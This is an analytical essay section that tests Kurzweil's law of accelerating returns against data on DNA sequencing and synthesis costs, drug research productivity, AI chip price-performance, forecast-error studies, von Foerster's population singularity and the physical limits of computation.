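Kurzweil (2006) was more confident, telling an audience that he could give a figure for the cost of sequencing a base pair in 2012 and that it was likely to be right, because such trends were "very smooth". If the cost had kept halving at the rate of the preceding years, the $11.5 million genome of July 2006 would have cost nearly $900,000 six years later. If it had halved every year, the genome would have cost about $180,000. The actual cost was about $6,000. Extrapolating either trend would have correctly predicted a large fall in cost, but the predicted price would have been 30 to 150 times too high.

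### Writing DNA

DNA synthesis, or writing, means building a chosen sequence from chemicals. Companies make short single strands, called oligos, and join them into whole genes. Carlson has tracked synthesis alongside sequencing since 2003 in charts that the journalist Oliver Morton named "Carlson curves". Some show the cost per base, and others show how many bases one person can read or write in a day with machines on the market. He wrote in an early post that he meant them as a rough picture of changing productivity, not as a Moore's law for biology.

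The productivity curve for synthesis flattened around 2002 and rose again by 2007. Carlson estimated that one person with sixteen machines, which together cost just under $5 million, could then write 2.5 million bases a day as short single strands. The curve ends around 2008 because manufacturers released no new machines to the public after that. Carlson explained on Synthesis (2022) that the remaining service companies used proprietary instruments whose performance outsiders could not easily evaluate.

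The fall in prices also slowed. In *On DNA and Transistors* (2016), Carlson estimated that gene prices were falling by only about 5 percent a year. At that rate, prices take between thirteen and fourteen years to halve. In the same period, computation would become about 250 times cheaper at Epoch's rate for AI chips.

In 2013, Gen9 was selling genes for around seven cents a base, and the head of another company, Cambrian Genomics, suggested that costs would fall 100,000-fold. Carlson expected competition to lower prices substantially within a year, provided the technologies worked. In 2016, however, he knew of nobody outside universities who paid as little as seven cents. The supplier GenScript reported an average price of 34 cents per base pair for 2014, which Carlson converted to 17 cents per base because a pair contains two bases.

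In January 2026 the Californian company Elegen advertised genes at seven cents per base pair, according to BriefGlance's *Elegen Slashes DNA Synthesis Costs, Igniting a Biotech Arms Race* (2026). If Gen9's seven cents was for a single base rather than a pair, Elegen's price is half of what Gen9's was thirteen years earlier, which is almost exactly what a decline of 5 percent a year would produce. Elegen also promises as few as one error in 70,000 base pairs, so the price alone understates the improvement. But the drop in advertised price is still far smaller than the 100,000-fold fall that Cambrian's chief had in mind.

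Part of the reason is that the standard chemistry is several decades old and has limited how far the price can fall. Carlson thinks the market matters as well. Chipmakers can afford to cut the price of a transistor because customers then buy so many more that total revenue still grows. A drug or chemical company may need many versions of a gene during development, but once it finds the right one, it can put that gene into a living cell, which copies it for free. Cheaper DNA therefore doesn't bring in enough new orders to make up for the lower price. By one estimate he cites, the world market for synthetic genes in 2014 was $137 million, too little to attract investment on the scale of the chip industry.

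The price of sequencing DNA fell nearly a thousandfold in four years, while the price of synthesizing it took over a decade to halve. This difference is a problem for the law of accelerating returns as a general law, because both technologies handle the same information, often in the same laboratories, and both can draw on better computers and tools. Kurzweil's account of tools that help to build better tools leaves out whether there will be enough demand for the product to pay for the next generation. Carlson suggested in 2022 that storing computer data in DNA might eventually create that demand for synthesis, since customers would pay for every base.

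### From cheap data to new drugs

Kurzweil means premise 2 to cover more than low prices. In the 2006 talk he said that information technology includes "our understanding of biology" and will ultimately underlie everything of importance. He compared research to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but physicists can predict the gas's pressure very precisely. On this view, a single project may fail while the field advances on schedule.

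The supply of data supports him. The NHGRI centres had produced about 560 billion bases between 2001 and October 2007, and by May 2022 their total was about 20 quadrillion, some 35,000 times as many. Meanwhile, NHGRI's yearly budget for the centres fell from a peak of $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020. Researchers can now plan studies that nobody could have paid for in 2007, such as a project by the Mayo Clinic and the equipment maker Thermo Fisher to sequence on the order of a million samples.

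Drug research shows the opposite trend. In a 2012 paper, summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over the sixty years to 2010, after inflation. They called this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell contrasts this decline with progress in the tools of drug research, which had improved as fast as computer chips, or faster in the case of sequencing. DNA sequencing had become ten billion times cheaper by the end of the period, according to a profile of Scannell by Molecule.

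Drug research became much less productive even as its tools improved greatly. The National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell* reports that Scannell has come to suspect the tests researchers use to choose drug candidates. A test on cells or mice is useful only if it predicts what happens in patients, and he considers poor prediction perhaps the main bottleneck.

Cheaper data may not help, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one candidate in a thousand would work in patients, and a laboratory test passes 60 percent of the good candidates and 10 percent of the bad. Of a million candidates, the test passes 600 good ones and 99,900 bad ones, so only about one in 170 of those that go on to further trials will work. If screening becomes ten times cheaper and a company tests ten million candidates, it gets ten times as many leads, but the proportion that work is still one in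 170, so each success costs just as much in later trials. If instead the test improves and passes only 1 percent of the bad candidates, the proportion rises to one in eighteen.

Cheap data can also reduce only the part of the budget spent on data. Carlson makes this point about synthesis. If a product costs $50 million to develop, cutting the DNA bill from $50,000 to $500 saves about 0.1% of the total. Scannell also weighs economic, regulatory and organisational causes of the decline, which a cheaper genome does little to address.

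Kurzweil's defenders can reply that a count of new drugs can miss gains in medical value, because a cure and a slight improvement on an older pill each count as one drug. Sequencing also has uses outside drug research. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that several studies have found that nearly 12 percent of healthy people who have their genomes sequenced carry a variant that raises their risk of a disease doctors can monitor, prevent or treat.

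The halving every nine years describes the period up to 2010, and Scannell later co-wrote an article on the breaking of Eroom's law. Cheap genomes could have had little effect on approvals before 2010, because most of the fall in sequencing costs came between 2007 and 2011 and a drug often takes ten years or more to get from the first idea to approval. The drugs that benefited most from cheap sequencing may have begun to arrive only in the 2020s. But sequencing and many of the other tools had already been getting cheaper for decades before 2007, while the cost of each new drug kept rising.

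## Testing the extrapolations against later data

Premise 3 is that computation will keep getting exponentially cheaper for decades. In 2001 Kurzweil published a formula that gives a value for every year of this century, so the values for the first quarter of the century can now be checked. Other researchers have tested the underlying method, fitting a trend to past costs and extending it, on dozens of technologies.

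### Kurzweil's growth model

Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model of why computing accelerates. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the amount spent on computation. The model makes two assumptions:

- V = C₁W, so computing power is proportional to knowledge;
- dW/dt = C₂NV, so knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computation people pay for, which is spending times power per dollar.

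C₁ and C₂ are constants. Kurzweil considers the first assumption conservative because separate innovations usually multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design each multiply the speed by some factor.

If spending stays constant, substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = (C₁C₂N)W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

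Now suppose that spending grows exponentially, N = N₀e^(gt). The percentage growth rate of knowledge is C₁C₂N₀e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂N₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)],

a true double exponential. All of the acceleration comes from the spending. If N levels off, growth in computing power goes back to being a plain exponential.

Kurzweil reaches the same conclusion but prints a different solution, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which is an exponential of time squared, not the double exponential he calls it. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression reduces to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, while a double exponential's rises by the same percentage, so it soon falls far behind. After six years, 2^(t²) has reached about 69 billion, against 9 billion billion for the double exponential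 tabulated in the first section. The error is only in the algebra, since his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.

### The fitted curve and real machines

To match the data on actual computers, Kurzweil used another formula, and this one is a true double exponential:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 buys one computation about every 28 hours. For 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 buys 2.5 billion computations per second.

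| Year | $1,000 buys, in cps | Doubling time on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The curve fits the twentieth century but is hard to reconcile with the model. On the curve, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century (20.40 divided by 6.00). In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computation should have risen 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, or 1.2 percent a year. But the computing industry grew from little more than punched-card machines for the census in 1900 to one of the largest industries in the world by 2000. Spending therefore rose by far more than 3.4-fold, and computing power responded to it much less than the model implies.

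The curve's forecast for 2010 held up if graphics chips are counted. Nvidia's GTX 480 sold for $499 that year and had a peak speed of about 1.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That is 2.7 trillion per $1,000, more than twice the forecast. The best desktop processor at about $1,000 reached only around 100 billion, a tenth of the forecast.

For 2026 the forecast is much too high. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At Epoch's 2025 price of $26,000, $1,000 buys nearly 4 × 10¹³ operations per second. The average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought a little more than twice as much, so 10¹⁴ for $1,000 is a reasonable round figure for today. Kurzweil worked in constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2000 had roughly the buying power of $1,900 now, which raises the figure to 2 × 10¹⁴. His curve passed that level in 2017 and is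 now about 500 times higher. Counting 4-bit operations, which the newest chips perform about four times as fast as 16-bit ones, would reduce the gap to a factor of a little over 100.

His values for 2000 and later do include an allowance, because they refer to the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. He reckoned the allowance was worth about six years of progress, though it is hard to see where it enters the printed formula, which has no jump at 2000. Dividing the forecast by 100 gives about 10¹⁵ conventional operations per second, and the real chips fall short of that by a factor of five.

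But the 16-bit arithmetic of an AI chip is already the simpler kind that neural networks use. An H100 does it about fifteen times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the 10¹⁴ figure already includes part of the hundredfold saving, and dividing the forecast by 100 counts that part twice. A fair comparison applies the factor of 100 to conventional arithmetic instead. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with a list price of $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Adjusting for inflation and granting the full factor of 100 gives 10¹⁶, a tenth of the forecast. So the curve is three years ahead of actual hardware on the most generous reading and about nine years ahead on the stricter one.

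Either way, the error comes from the curve's acceleration. The curve rises by a factor of nearly 100,000 between 2010 and 2026. The actual gain from the GTX 480 to the average AI chip was about 40-fold, or 55-fold after adjusting for inflation. The adjusted gain amounts to a doubling every two and three-quarter years. This comparison is rough because the kinds of chip and their buyers differ, but the rate is closer to the slower of the measured series than to the faster ones.

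Kurzweil's shorter forecasts for supercomputers were more accurate. He repeated IBM's projection that its Blue Gene machine would perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005. Blue Gene reached 0.28 × 10¹⁵ that year, and another IBM machine passed 10¹⁵ in 2008. He also expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶, his estimate for one human brain, by 2010. IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012, at full 64-bit precision. An eleven-year forecast that misses by two years is a good one, though governments helped by paying for ever larger machines.

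### The condition for 2045

Kurzweil's date for the singularity depends on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s. The curve in his 2001 essay reaches that level slightly later, near the end of 2048, and the essay predicts that $1,000 will buy the computing power of the whole human race around 2049. His 2005 book moved the milestone a few years earlier.

Reaching 10²⁶ from today's 10¹⁴ would take a trillionfold increase, or forty doublings. At the 1.7 years per doubling that Epoch measured for AI chips, that would take 68 years. If the doubling time lengthened to 2.2 years, it would take 88. These doubling times put the date when the condition is met between 2094 and 2114. Using 2005 dollars would bring those dates forward by less than two years. To meet the condition in 2045, price-performance would have to double every six months from now on, more than three times the rate Epoch measured.

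The intermediate milestone is also late. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the 2005 book, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s. That is ten doublings from today, so at 1.7 years each it would arrive in about 2043. After the early 2030s, the book's timeline leaves little more than a decade for the remaining nine powers of ten, which would require a doubling about every five months.

The sixteen-month doubling time in his 2024 book is also too slow to meet the 2005 book's condition by 2045. Nineteen years at that rate is a little over fourteen doublings, which would take $1,000 from 10¹⁴ cps to about 2 × 10¹⁸, one fifty-millionth of what the condition requires. The condition would be met in about 2079.

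Even a doubling time of sixteen months may be too fast for a forecast. The book's 11,200-fold gain since 2005 ends with a Google AI chip. If $1,000 bought roughly 10¹⁴ cps in 2023, that gain implies it bought about 10¹⁰ in 2005, which is what an ordinary desktop processor of that year could do. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from a one-time switch from general-purpose processors to chips specialised for low-precision arithmetic.

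Kurzweil places the singularity at the point when a year's new hardware has a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Missing that condition does not refute the singularity, because the condition was never well justified. AI Impacts asks why the singularity should not come in the early 2030s, when a year's new hardware would first match all human brains. It suggests that the billionfold figure might make sense as a level by which something drastic should already have happened. It also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's production of hardware with the total stock of human brains. This difference matters little if machines last only a few years.

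### How much spending helps

Kurzweil's threshold combines the price of computing with a world budget of a trillion dollars a year, so a bigger budget would bring the date forward. Epoch estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. At 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, that bought about 6 × 10²¹ operations per second. If quarterly sales had grown steadily since the start of 2023, the chips sold in those three years would total roughly 2 × 10²² operations per second.

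The performance sold per quarter was doubling about every six months. If the installed total kept growing at that pace, it would reach 10²⁶, the capacity Kurzweil gives to all living human brains, in about 2032, and a billion times that in about 2047. Both dates are close to his. But most of the growth came from spending, which rose sixteenfold in under three years. At that rate, spending on AI chips would exceed the world's economic output by about 2032. After that, only better price-performance could increase the performance produced each year.

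The table shows when each year's new chips would reach Kurzweil's two levels, assuming a constant yearly budget and a doubling time of 1.7 years.

| Yearly spending | 10²⁶ cps made per year | 10³⁵ cps made per year |
|---|---|---|
| $240 billion (late 2025 pace) | 2046 | 2097 |
| $1 trillion | 2043 | 2094 |
| $10 trillion | 2037 | 2088 |
| $100 trillion (most of world output) | 2032 | 2082 |

Spending ten times as much saves only 3.3 doublings, or less than six years. More spending can therefore move the date for the lower level by a decade or so, but it cannot bring the date for the upper level anywhere near 2045. With the trillion-dollar budget that Kurzweil assumed, the lower level is reached in 2043. A reader who accepts his estimate of the brain's computing capacity and thinks that matching humanity's total is enough could still defend a date in the 2040s, but would need a different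 argument from his.

### Forecast errors for 53 technologies

The dates so far are single numbers, which are hard to judge without a margin of error. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large that margin should be. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For every possible starting year, they used only the six most recent costs at that point to forecast later ones, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead.

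Their model is a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. Then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures how bumpy the decline is. For transistors μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24. So the cost fell by about 39 percent in a typical year, and in two years out of three the change in the logarithm was between −0.26 and −0.74.

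The usual alternative to a random walk is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past prices and treat each deviation as temporary. If a shortage makes chips more expensive this year, the straight-line forecast puts prices back on the old trend next year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecast starts from the latest price. Shocks therefore accumulate, and uncertainty grows with time even when the forecaster knows the drift (the average rate of change) exactly.

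In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from a limited number of past changes, m. For a forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond derive the expected squared error, in units of K²:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from a small error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year and so dominates in the long run. With five past changes, the second bracket is 1.2 at one year, 10 at five years and 100 at twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of the bracket, so at twenty years it is about nine times the error at one year.

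The real errors grew with the horizon in this way, but their squares were about twice as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond found that this was because good years tend to follow good years, and bad years tend to follow bad ones. When they added a parameter for this persistence and set it to 0.63, the formula matched the errors well at nearly all horizons.

To apply their method to computing, we assume a doubling time of 1.7 years estimated from 37 past yearly changes, the year-to-year variability of transistor costs (K = 0.24), and a persistence of 0.63. The range in the table should contain the true gain 95 percent of the time.

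| Years ahead | Central forecast of gain | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.7-fold | 1.8 to 33 |
| 10 | 59-fold | 6 to 560 |
| 19 (to 2045) | 2,300-fold | 75 to 71,000 |

In 2045, $1,000 should buy about 2 × 10¹⁷ cps, and anything from 8 × 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10¹⁸ would be unsurprising. A gain of at least 75-fold supports the modest form of premise 3 well. The trillionfold gain that Kurzweil's condition requires is more than eleven standard deviations above the central estimate, and still more than seven above it if the forecast uses the more erratic record of DRAM chips (K = 0.38). A defender could answer that intelligent machines will design better chips and so break with the past record. That may be right, but the case for 2045 would then depend on what the machines can do rather than on the price trend.

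The true range may be somewhat wider. Farmer and Lafond dropped thirteen technologies whose costs showed no clear fall, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the start, without the whole record, would not have known which technologies to leave out. At long horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the bias was not statistically significant up to eleven years. The method has not been tested beyond twenty years, so it cannot give a margin of error for a date like 2094.

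Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. DNA sequencing has the steepest decline in the data (μ = −0.84) and the largest shocks (K = 0.83). A ten-year forecast for sequencing, based on the dozen yearly changes available, has a margin of at least 10,000-fold in each direction. That range would have covered both the collapse in price and the slowdown that followed, but it would have been too wide to be useful for planning a laboratory.

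### Time or production

Extrapolating a trend by date assumes that costs fall because time passes. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that they fall because people gain experience by making things. Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, cuts the cost per unit by a fixed percentage. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both ideas and four others against past data on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by the date-based version, which the paper calls Moore's law.

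Moore's law and Wright's law forecast almost equally well because production in almost every industry studied had itself grown exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−mt), as in Moore's law, then t = ln(x)/g up to a constant, and substituting gives a cost proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law. As long as production keeps growing at a steady rate, nobody can tell from the data whether cost depends on time or on cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods also tend to err in the same direction. When one forecasts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount.

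The two forecasts would diverge if production stopped growing. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the AI computing performance sold per quarter rose about 40-fold, and its price fell by a factor of 2.5. Treated as a learning curve, this is a price drop of about 16 percent for each doubling of production. If sales then stayed at their late 2025 level for ten years, a forecast based only on time would have computation become 59 times cheaper. Cumulative production would grow only about twelvefold, so under Wright's law the price would fall by slightly less than half. Three years of data are far too few to establish a learning rate for AI chips, so these figures only illustrate the contrast between the forecasts. If Wright's law holds, the trend in premise 3 will last only as long as buyers keep buying exponentially more computation.

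Kurzweil's model is closer to Wright's law than to a model in which cost depends only on time, because knowledge in it grows with the computation people pay for. But the response is stronger than in Wright's law. Under Wright's law, steady exponential growth in production makes cost fall at a constant percentage rate, while in Kurzweil's model steady exponential growth in spending makes that rate increase over time.

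Nagy and colleagues also tested whether information technology is a special case. They found that it improves faster than other technologies but follows the same pattern as beer and gas pipelines. They caution that other work had found computing to improve faster than exponentially over long periods. If so, a constant rate is a good approximation only over shorter periods, and they suspect that the calendar method would do markedly worse than Wright's over long horizons.

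### The forecast of infinite population

The most famous extrapolation to a singularity is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November.

The argument behind the date was serious. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. Von Foerster and his co-authors reasoned that humans communicate and can band together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They let the growth rate rise with the population N, roughly in proportion to it, which makes dN/dt proportional to N². That is singular growth, and the solution is a hyperbola:

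N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

with k close to 1, K here a constant of the fit, and t₀ the date of the singularity. Kurzweil's model would behave the same way if spending on computation grew in proportion to computing power itself, because dW/dt would then be proportional to W².

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (1960) fitted a formula for population growth to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best values were K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years in t₀, the date at which the formula makes the population infinite. The data typically deviated from the curve by only 7 percent. The paper also argued that the date was robust, because with the figures available in their day Charlemagne could have calculated it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The 1960 forecast extended the curve by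 only 4 percent of the period it covered, so the paper estimated that the date was right to within about ten years. However, all the growth from three billion people to infinity fell within that extension.

The forecast did well for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist who followed it closely, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula beat many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993. For the middle of 2023 the formula gives about 54 billion people, but the actual population was 8.06 billion.

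The population growth rate departed from the formula some twenty to thirty years before the total dropped below the curve. The formula requires the yearly rate to keep rising, from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.9 percent in 1993 and 10 percent in 2017. The real rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* dates the peak to 1970. Growth rates can also be used to test Kurzweil's 2001 formula, which required a doubling time of eleven months by 2023. By then his own figure had lengthened to sixteen months.

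People began having fewer children, which the equation did not allow for. The birth rate today is slightly under half what it was in 1960. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, thinks the mistake was to treat a passing phase of demographic history as a universal law, and does not fault the mathematics. Von Foerster and his co-authors did state that their forecast depended on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and they wanted governments to prevent that. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for the birth rate, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one proposal. The birth rate fell without any such worldwide scheme.

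Later researchers fitted the same kind of curve and got different dates. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and took the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the transition to a new regime had already begun. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data up to 2023 and got 2030. He also found that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, population followed a different, much slower curve, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The two thousand years of apparently steady acceleration behind the 1960 forecast therefore covered two separate regimes.

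Since population cannot become infinite, Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, just 2 percent above the 2023 figure. His new curve fits the recent slowdown well, but he chose a formula that puts the peak in the same year the old hyperbola would have reached infinity. The data up to 2023 show population growing more slowly but not yet falling.

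## Limits to the trend: physics, cost and research effort

Von Foerster's forecast failed because people began having fewer children, a change that no curve fitted to past populations could have predicted. Premise 3 carries the same risk, because whether computation keeps getting cheaper depends on what has made it cheaper so far and how much further those causes can lower its cost.

### Five technologies and a sixth

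Kurzweil argues that the trend will continue because a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears the end of its S-curve. Computing has gone through four such changes, from electromechanical tabulators to relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, then integrated circuits.

In 2001 Kurzweil thought the sixth technology would obviously be three-dimensional circuits. Chips were flat, unlike the brain, and he expected engineers to build in three dimensions once transistors had shrunk to a few atoms across. His leading candidate was carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. He wrote that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain, and in his 2007 talk he raised the figure to 100 billion times.

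Neither half of that forecast has come true yet. Manufacturers still make processors from silicon, and the transistors are much bigger than a few atoms. In the process the industry calls "3 nanometre", neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. An industry roadmap cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) projects that this distance will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

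### Where the gains since 2010 came from

Computing kept improving anyway, mainly because designers got more work out of each transistor. In the decade between Nvidia's K20X of 2012 and its H100, the speed at which one chip runs a trained AI model rose about a thousandfold. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes this gain to four causes in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023).

| Cause | Gain | Doublings |
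|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 8 | 16-fold | 4.0 |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5-fold | 3.6 |
| Newer manufacturing processes, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| Skipping zeros in the AI model | 2-fold | 1.0 |

Newer manufacturing processes, which are central to Moore's law, accounted for only slightly more than one in ten of the doublings. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk, Merritt calls this a huge change from a generation ago.

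The gain from instructions comes from reducing the energy used on overhead. In Dally's example, a chip uses 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction, but 1.5 to multiply and add a pair of 16-bit numbers. If one instruction starts a whole block of multiplications, the overhead drops from twenty times the useful work to about a fifth of it. This suits AI, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and graphics chips, which do thousands of operations in parallel, but it helps ordinary software much less.

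Dally's thousandfold gain is in performance per chip, not per dollar, and it compares Nvidia's best case with an old Nvidia product. Broader data show smaller gains but support the same explanation. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips, whose speed at a fixed precision doubled every 2.3 years. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic on specialised circuits increased speed another tenfold.

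Most of these gains can't be repeated. Going from 32 bits to 8 took two halvings. The newest chips have already made a third, to 4 bits, and no format can be shorter than one bit. Once overhead is down to a fifth of the useful work, removing the rest would save only about a sixth of the energy. Dally is more hopeful and points to a test chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per joule, ten times as many as the H100. However, the test chip's figure is for 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, while the H100's is for 8-bit numbers.

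Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. In Epoch's data, memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every four years, a gain of less than sixfold over a decade, compared with twentyfold for arithmetic at a fixed precision. The price-performance figures use peak speed, so they probably overstate progress by a growing amount. Fetching data also takes far more energy than computing with it. In a table of older chip data that Dally reproduces, reading a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, and multiplying it takes 3.7.

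Manufacturers responded by stacking memory chips and packaging the stacks beside the processor. Stacked memory is the part of Kurzweil's sixth technology that has arrived. The processor itself is still essentially flat, partly because of heat. If engineers stacked ten layers of logic, the heat from all ten would have to escape through roughly the same surface as the heat from one, and a flat H100 already draws 700 watts. Kurzweil was right that price-performance would keep improving after transistors became harder to shrink, but the improvement came from better use of his fifth technology.

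### What four takeovers can prove

Four takeovers in a row are some evidence for a fifth, but not much. Even if each had only an even chance of success, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. Kurzweil also chose computing with hindsight, when it was already famous for its continued improvement. Air travel followed a similar pattern for a while. Jets replaced propeller planes and airliners became much faster, then the supersonic Concorde entered service in the 1970s. Airlines retired it in 2003, and passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

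The history also fits poorly with the idea that a technology's decline prompts the development of its replacement. By Kurzweil's own dates, the transistor appeared around 1947, before vacuum tubes had peaked. CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election five years later. Researchers have plenty of candidate successors now, which is encouraging, but a candidate does not always become a product. Nanotube circuits were "already working in laboratories" in 2001, and a quarter of a century later nobody sells a processor built from them.

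Gray was more careful in 1999. He said the industry had sustained its doublings by inventing its way around each barrier, and that progress would stop the next day if the industry stopped innovating. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". On either view, the succession of technologies shows what engineers have managed so far, but gives no reason to expect the next technology to arrive on schedule. A gap of ten or twenty years between two technologies would make a forecast for 2045 wrong without contradicting the pattern.

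### How near the physical limits are

Erasing information takes energy. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one, so the lost information ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy per bit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 20°C that is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. When an AND gate outputs a 0, for example, nobody can tell from the output which of three possible inputs produced it.

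An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, or 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, although each operation involves many bits. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) estimated that processors would reach the limit within 15 to 60 years if their efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years, as it had since 1946. The 60-year figure roughly corresponds to erasing one bit per computation. Efficiency has improved more slowly since 2000, with Ho and colleagues citing a doubling time of 2.7 years.

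Present transistors will run into trouble well before Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient they can become by adding up two costs:

- switching transistors, which is the energy per switch times the number of switches per operation. A reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum, or heat would flip it at random;
- charging the wires between transistors, which is capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage squared.

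Lowering the voltage offers the biggest saving, since halving it cuts the wire energy to a quarter. Chips run at about 0.7 volts today. Ho and colleagues consider 0.1 volts the lowest practical level, because at very low voltages a transistor that is off conducts almost as well as one that is on. The capacitance of the wires has barely changed since 2007.

Their central estimate leaves room for a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency over the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so a limit anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising. According to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has been growing 40 percent a year. At that pace, chips would reach the 200-fold limit around 2038, sixteen years after the H100 appeared. The wider range of limits gives dates from 2033 to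 2043.

The ultimate limits are much further away. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to one kilogram of matter, counting all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. No real machine comes close, because nearly all of its energy remains in the mass of its particles instead of being used for computation, and it uses billions of electrons to store a single bit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives tighter bounds from the effects of gravity, and gives 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei.

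The table compares these limits with an H100. The dates assume that efficiency keeps growing 40 percent a year and that chip speed doubles every 2.3 years. The comparison with Landauer's limit assumes 500 erased bits per 16-bit operation, a rough figure based on the size of a multiplier circuit.

| Limit | Room above an H100 | Date at recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Present transistor technology | 200-fold in energy | about 2038 |
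| Landauer's minimum | 500,000-fold in energy | about 2061 |
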